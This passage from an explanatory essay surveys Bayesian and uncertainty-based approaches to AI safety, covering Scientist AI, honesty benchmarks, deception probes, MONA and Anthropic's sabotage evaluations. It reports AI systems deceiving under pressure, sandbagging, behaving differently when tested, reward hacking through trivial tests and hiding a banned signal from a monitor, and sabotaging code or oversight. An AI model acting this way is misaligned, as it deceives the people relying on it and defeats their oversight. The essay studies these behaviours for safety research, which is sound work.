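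### Whether the assumptions can hold

Both guarantees require the true theory to have enough prior weight. No choice of α would have helped Anna with the machine that strictly alternates heads and tails, because none of her theories included the alternation. Cohen and colleagues admit that "there will always be mismatch" between a program's model of a person and the person. They hope a close approximation to the truth would be nearly as safe, but they didn't prove it. They also have no general method for estimating the true model's prior weight, which designers need in order to choose α.

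In the online discussion, Cohen argued that imitation makes this assumption easier to meet in theory. A program that imitates a person only has to model that person, and it can be larger than the person it models, whereas a program that models the whole world also has to model the computer it runs on. He accepted that, in practice, nobody could check every model simpler than a human brain. Bengio and his co-authors suggested working with partial theories, much as people tell cautious stories about what might go wrong, but had not yet derived bounds for them.

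Accurate inference is another requirement, and approximate posteriors for neural networks can be badly overconfident. Papamarkou and colleagues consider full posteriors infeasible for large language models. They also cite tests in which pretrained language models' predictions often broke rules of Bayesian updating as text accumulated. One commenter on Cohen's post thought most of the danger comes from the ways that ordinary training is not Bayesian.

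Bengio replies in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that a neural network can learn to estimate the posterior, and that more computation should bring its estimates closer to the exact answer. Safety could then improve as AI systems become more powerful, whereas in most disaster scenarios it gets worse. But this network would make errors too, and an agent might learn to propose exactly the actions whose harm the network underestimates. Bengio lists this as an open question, and reward models have the same weakness.

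### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, and his co-authors made the guardrail part of a larger proposal called Scientist AI. This system would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals, and could supervise systems that act. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, that year to build it. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero had $30 million in funding, and that Bengio thought the guardrail had to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

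The design addresses the problem with Ellen, whose stake in the paintings gave her a reason to lie. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training an assistant to please people makes it care about the consequences of what it says, which leads to flattery and unintended goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how to train a predictor without such a stake:

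1. Convert ordinary text into statements about who said what. A web page that calls a product safe becomes evidence that somebody called it safe, and whether it is safe remains a separate question.
2. Train the predictor to approximate the posterior probability of each statement, using a fixed data set. Nobody may reward it, or choose between versions of it, because of what its predictions caused.
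3. Put any decisions about actions in separate code that people can audit. Before this code releases an answer, it asks the predictor how much more probable harm would be if it released the answer than if it withheld it.

The difference between explaining text and imitating it can be large. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of being safe, and its seller would call it safe 95% of the time if it were and 90% if it weren't. A model that imitates sellers would call the product safe 92.5% of the time. A Bayesian who heard the seller call it safe would give only a 51% chance that it is.

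Bengio and colleagues define honesty as being calibrated, fair and non-strategic. The last requirement excludes Ellen, because she chooses her answers for their effect on buyers. Calibration alone would not exclude her. A predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong, for instance because it has too little data or a bad prior.

Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

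P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The formula is simple algebra, so the argument depends on both numbers being small.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If such harm required 50 false reports of safety, and a random predictor had an independent 10% chance of making each one, R would be 10⁻⁵⁰. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

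The weak point is the assumption that the false reports are independent. A network could learn one feature that lowers its estimate of harm in a whole class of cases, and that feature could produce all 50 false reports. Bengio and colleagues reply that training could favour such a feature only if it happened to correlate with something else that training rewards. The theorem assumes that such correlations are rare enough. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is plausible but don't prove it.

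They also discuss eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of ensuring that a model's output reflects what it internally represents. Their predictor can output its reasons as explicit statements, each with its own probability, and training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. They acknowledge that this is only a partial solution, because a network may contain information that it can't express in such statements.

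The paper has several other gaps. It sets out requirements for converting text into statements, but not a finished method. It defines safety relative to the posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards the data don't reveal. It also leaves out misuse and the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. These checks would help most if their weaknesses differed from the predictor's.

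LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. Those conditions matter more than how small the chance is, because nobody has yet measured C or R for a real system.

### Measuring honesty directly

Since neither accuracy nor calibration measures honesty, researchers have built separate tests for it. In 2025 Richard Ren and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, released a benchmark called MASK. They first asked language models factual questions in neutral ways to find out what the models believed. They then pressured the models to say something else, for instance by giving them the role of a publicist for a company with something to hide. They measured accuracy by comparing the neutral answers with the facts, and honesty by comparing the answers under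 pressure with the neutral ones.

Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many frontier models readily contradicted their own neutral answers. This is good evidence that honesty doesn't automatically improve with knowledge.

A simple form of uncertainty estimation did help here. MASK asked for the model's belief in several ways and checked that the answers agreed, because a model with no stable belief can't contradict one. This separates ignorance from lying, but it doesn't detect every lie, because if a model gives the same false answer in neutral conditions and under pressure, MASK counts it as an honest mistake.

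Another method uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers its units compute while it processes text. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes on examples of honest and deceptive text, using the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation.

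The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. But if only 1 response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 of every 100 alarms at that threshold would be false. Goldowsky-Dill and his colleagues considered the probes promising but not yet a robust defence.

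A probe can detect a lie that the model repeats in every sample, which semantic entropy can't do. However, it needs labelled examples of deception, and most of those come from models instructed or pressured to deceive. Like any classifier, a probe trained on such examples is vulnerable to distribution shift, and it may miss deception that arises in another way.

Frontier models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced the rule-breaking. The improvement in ordinary use may therefore be smaller. Bengio and colleagues cite further evidence from 2025 and 2026 that models can detect evaluations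 and adjust their behaviour, so testers have a practical reason to worry that a model may be "honest until circumstances change".

The UK AI Security Institute ran an exercise on the same problem in 2025. One team trained several models, some of which deliberately did badly in certain conditions, and another team tried to identify the deceptive ones but couldn't do so reliably. Tests of the models' answers failed because the deceptive models imitated weaker ones so convincingly that their false answers looked like honest ignorance. Further training on a correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which would cause false alarms.

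## How researchers from the tradition have approached alignment

The AI Security Institute, which ran that exercise, grew out of a UK government taskforce whose first research director was Yarin Gal. Several other researchers linked to the Cambridge group have worked on wrong goals and deception, two central concerns of AI alignment. They mostly reserved uncertainty estimates for problems of ignorance. For goals and deception, they attacked systems to find weaknesses, changed what was rewarded in training, or tested how much harm a model was capable of causing. Neil Lawrence, by contrast, thinks much of the worry about superintelligent machines is misconceived.

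These careers are only illustrations. A few people who chose to work on AI safety cannot show what the tradition as a whole believes.

### Attacking systems to find their weaknesses

In 2018 Gal was still using uncertainty as a defence, even against deliberate attacks. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model confidently gives a wrong answer. Gal and Lewis Smith proved that an idealised Bayesian neural network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. The idea is that altered images lie away from the training data, where a good posterior gives uncertain predictions. Real networks that relied on dropout were sometimes confident there anyway, and Gal and Smith used those failures to suggest a new attack.

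OATML announced Gal's appointment to the taskforce on 20 September 2023. The taskforce was concerned that more capable AI could increase threats to cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to Christ Church, Oxford's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*. Many such threats come from misuse, where the model does what its user wants. Better calibration doesn't help there, because a model that is rightly confident about how to write malicious software is more useful to a criminal than one that is guessing.

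At the taskforce, Gal founded a team to work on safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. One of his doctoral students now leads the institute's red-teaming group, which attacks the safeguards of leading models, according to *Xander Davies* by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Good average performance gives little assurance that a safeguard will hold, because if it stops 999 of every 1,000 wordings of a dangerous request, an attacker only has to find the other one.

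In May 2026, the institute's site listed Gal as research director. In July, his University of Oxford page listed him as an expert adviser to the institute and a former research director of the taskforce. The Oxford page is probably right because it is more recent.

Adam Gleave has a looser connection with the Cambridge group. He studied computer science at Cambridge from 2012 to 2016 and worked with Zoubin Ghahramani and Christian Steinruecken, according to Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. His CV lists a 2017 paper with Steinruecken on compressing text, which depends on probabilistic prediction because better predictions make smaller files. Gleave then did his doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, who may have influenced his approach to safety more than Cambridge did.

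Gleave's study of uncertainty in reward models had discouraging results. At FAR.AI, the non-profit he co-founded in 2022, he worked more on attacks on AI systems. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Gleave and nine colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program beat KataGo in more than 97% of their games, although amateurs could beat the program. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo did not detect the danger in time.

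KataGo was confidently wrong in an unfamiliar situation, the kind of failure Gal wanted uncertainty estimates to catch. A better estimate might have caught this one. But an attacker can also search for positions where the estimate itself is wrong, so the estimate has to be reliable in the worst case as well as on average. Gleave and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. FAR.AI's *Adam Gleave* describes his more recent focus as detecting and removing hidden or deceptive behaviour.

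### Changing what training rewards

Sebastian Farquhar, who did his doctorate under Gal at Oxford, belongs to the tradition's second generation. He joined Google DeepMind's safety team in 2022, according to OATML's *Sebastian Farquhar*. He had worked on AI policy before his doctorate, so he didn't come to alignment through Bayesian statistics. His main professional aim is to reduce the expected harm from catastrophic outcomes of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to MATS's *Sebastian Farquhar*.

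In his 2022 thesis, Farquhar found reasons to doubt approximate posteriors. With exact inference, a program can learn from data in stages, using the posterior from each stage as the prior for the next, and the order makes no difference. Farquhar reported that a Bayesian neural network with an approximate posterior could recognise handwritten digits almost perfectly when it learned them all together, but when it learned them a few at a time, it recognised the earlier ones no better than chance.

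Farquhar still used uncertainty where a model lacked information. He worked on semantic entropy and on CLAM, a method that prompts a language model to detect ambiguous questions and ask the user to clarify them. For agents that exploit flaws in their rewards, he used a method that doesn't estimate uncertainty.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, addressed reward hacking that takes several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward and the rewards that follow, so an agent can learn to set up a later trick. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It credits an action only with

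r = r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns points for valid, correct tests, and more points if the program passes them. The totals might be as follows, using invented scores.

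| Tests the agent writes | Points for the tests | Points for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because their total is higher. MONA compares only the two values of 0.9 when it trains the first step, so the agent has no reason to make the tests easy. In an experiment of this kind with a Gemini language model, ordinary training produced trivial tests. The MONA agent earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

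In another experiment, a model reviewed invented loan applications. It first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances doubtfully, and the monitor didn't detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score didn't change, and was about as high as a model could get without using nationality.

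An error bar on the model's predictions would not have revealed this hidden signal, because the model did not lack information. The rule that approval must be a forecast also mattered. The signal returned when Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten text.

MONA can't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. An agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about a plan's merits. MONA is also likely to rule out good strategies that no overseer could foresee, such as the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game, which experts first took for a blunder. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Their language-model tests had only two steps, and their longer tests used a toy grid world, so the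 results are weak evidence about agents that work for days.

### Testing what a model could do if it tried

David Duvenaud wrote his Cambridge thesis on Gaussian processes under Carl Rasmussen and Ghahramani. In an interview with Filan (2025), he said that he and Roger Grosse, a colleague at the University of Toronto, decided around 2017 to try to contribute to AI safety. According to Duvenaud's CV, he led the alignment evaluations team at the AI company Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024.

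The team wanted to show that a model could not secretly sabotage the people relying on it. They began by testing narrow skills, such as whether copies of a model could coordinate without communicating. Coordinating was trivial if the copies shared a lot of context and nearly impossible if they shared none, so the team didn't know how hard to make the test. They also couldn't combine the results into a convincing case for safety. Duvenaud compared this to working out how good a bank robber must be at lockpicking and persuasion, when the robber might find another way in.

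They switched to testing whole attacks, with some human or automatic oversight in place. *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024) describes four tests:

- **Sandbagging:** the model hides a dangerous ability from testers.
- **Undermining oversight:** the model is supposed to monitor another system, but does the job badly on purpose.
- **Human decision sabotage:** the model steers a person towards a bad decision, for example with a misleading summary.
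- **Code sabotage:** the model inserts a security flaw while appearing to help a programmer.

The team set the models up to attempt sabotage because they were measuring ability rather than inclination. In the decision test, the models used obvious methods, such as stressing the drawbacks of one option, and people mostly noticed. Duvenaud warned that someone with tens of thousands of pages to read would have to trust the model's account of them. He also told Filan that the evidence that the models of the time were safe came mostly from people's wide experience of using them, and only a little from these tests.

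Wide experience with a model is weaker evidence of how it will behave if the model is waiting for a good opportunity to do harm. If a model writes 100,000 pieces of code and sabotages one, reviewers who check a random 1% have a 99% chance of missing it. Such a model has to judge how likely a reviewer is to notice and whether a better chance will come later, so good calibration would make it more dangerous.

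Duvenaud kept working on uncertainty. In *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), he and three colleagues trained a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, and gave it the first answer before it predicted the second. This separates ignorance from noise. The glued coin, for example, always shows the same side. If seeing heads once raises the model's forecast of heads from 50% to 100%, the original 50% came from ignorance. The test can detect this ignorance, but it doesn't reveal a model's goals.

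Maike Osborne, who wrote a paper with Duvenaud, Rasmussen and Ghahramani in 2012, still uses Bayesian inference as the main tool, but applies it to AI evaluations. Osborne, who founded Oxford's Bayesian Governance Lab, objects in the Future of Life Institute's *Prof Maike Osborne* that people make serious decisions from single benchmark scores without asking how uncertain those scores are. For example, a model that fails all 50 tasks in a dangerous-skills test might still succeed at up to about 6% of such tasks, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes the model was trying, so if it failed on purpose, its actual success rate could be higher.

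### When aligned systems still leave people powerless

After leaving Anthropic, Duvenaud turned to a danger that could remain even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he wrote with Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and three others, argues in roughly four steps:

1. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
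2. AI could do much of this work better or with fewer resources.
3. Competition would then push companies and governments to replace people, even if nobody wanted the overall result.
4. People would lose the means to reverse it, because a strike has no force if nobody needs the strikers.

Filan objected that people would own the AI systems and could tell them to prevent this. Duvenaud answered that such systems would be like animal rights activists working for monkeys. Activists may be sincere and fairly effective, but they don't gain power the way organisations focused on growth do.

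Suppose systems that spend resources on people start with half of the economy and grow by 5% a year, while the other half grows by 7%. After a century, the first group's share has fallen to 13%, but the group is more than 130 times richer, so people might still live very well. Duvenaud accepts that good government could protect a place for humans, much as a city can preserve a green belt. He worries that people would have no way to recover if that protection failed.

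The paper's argument is plausible, but it depends on how strong the competition would be and whether laws could restrain it, and nobody can yet measure either. In an early attempt at measurement, Duvenaud and three colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Their results concern individual users, not companies or governments.

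Duvenaud now works mainly on keeping states and institutions aligned with human interests, according to MATS's *David Duvenaud*. He still considers deception important, and wrote in an online comment that research on treacherous turns was still underfunded and that gradual disempowerment was less ready for researchers to start working on.

### Lawrence's and Ghahramani's views

Neil Lawrence, the Gaussian process researcher who moved to Cambridge in 2019, also worries about institutions, but he rejects the idea of superintelligence. In 2016 he reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could pursue a goal disastrous for them. Lawrence objected that intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale independent of an agent's goals and resources. He also argued that uncertainty limits what any intelligence can predict.

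Chaotic systems such as the weather show how strict that limit can be. If a forecast's error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately gives only about ten more days of useful forecasts, and more computing power can't make up for the missing information.

In *The Atomic Human* (2024), Lawrence compares artificial general intelligence to an "artificial general vehicle", which he says makes no sense because a bicycle is best for some journeys and an aeroplane for others. He also stresses that people communicate at only about 2,000 bits a minute, compared with billions for computers. He thinks this limit shaped human intelligence and culture, and that people should not hand machines decisions that depend on human judgement.

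He is concerned with dangers that already exist. In *Living Together* (2017), he argued that people should fear machines without awareness more than machines with it, because systems that hold our personal data can influence us without our noticing. One remedy he has promoted is the data trust, in which trustees manage people's data on their behalf.

Lawrence's comparison is a good argument against a machine that is best at everything, but a machine could be dangerous without meeting that standard. Limits on long-range forecasting apply to people too, and a machine that was better than people at short-range planning, persuasion or hacking could have a decisive advantage. Others from the tradition also disagree with him about generality. Gal and Duvenaud, with many others, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes measuring AGI by comparing AI systems with a well-educated adult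 across ten broad abilities.

Ghahramani's public statements are more general. His old Cambridge page lists him as deputy academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists study the effects of AI. When the university announced the centre in December 2015, he said machines were nearing human ability at many tasks, and that researchers needed to understand where this was leading so that it would benefit humanity. That is a reason to study AI's effects broadly, but it doesn't commit him to Bostrom's view, Lawrence's view, or uncertainty estimates as the remedy.
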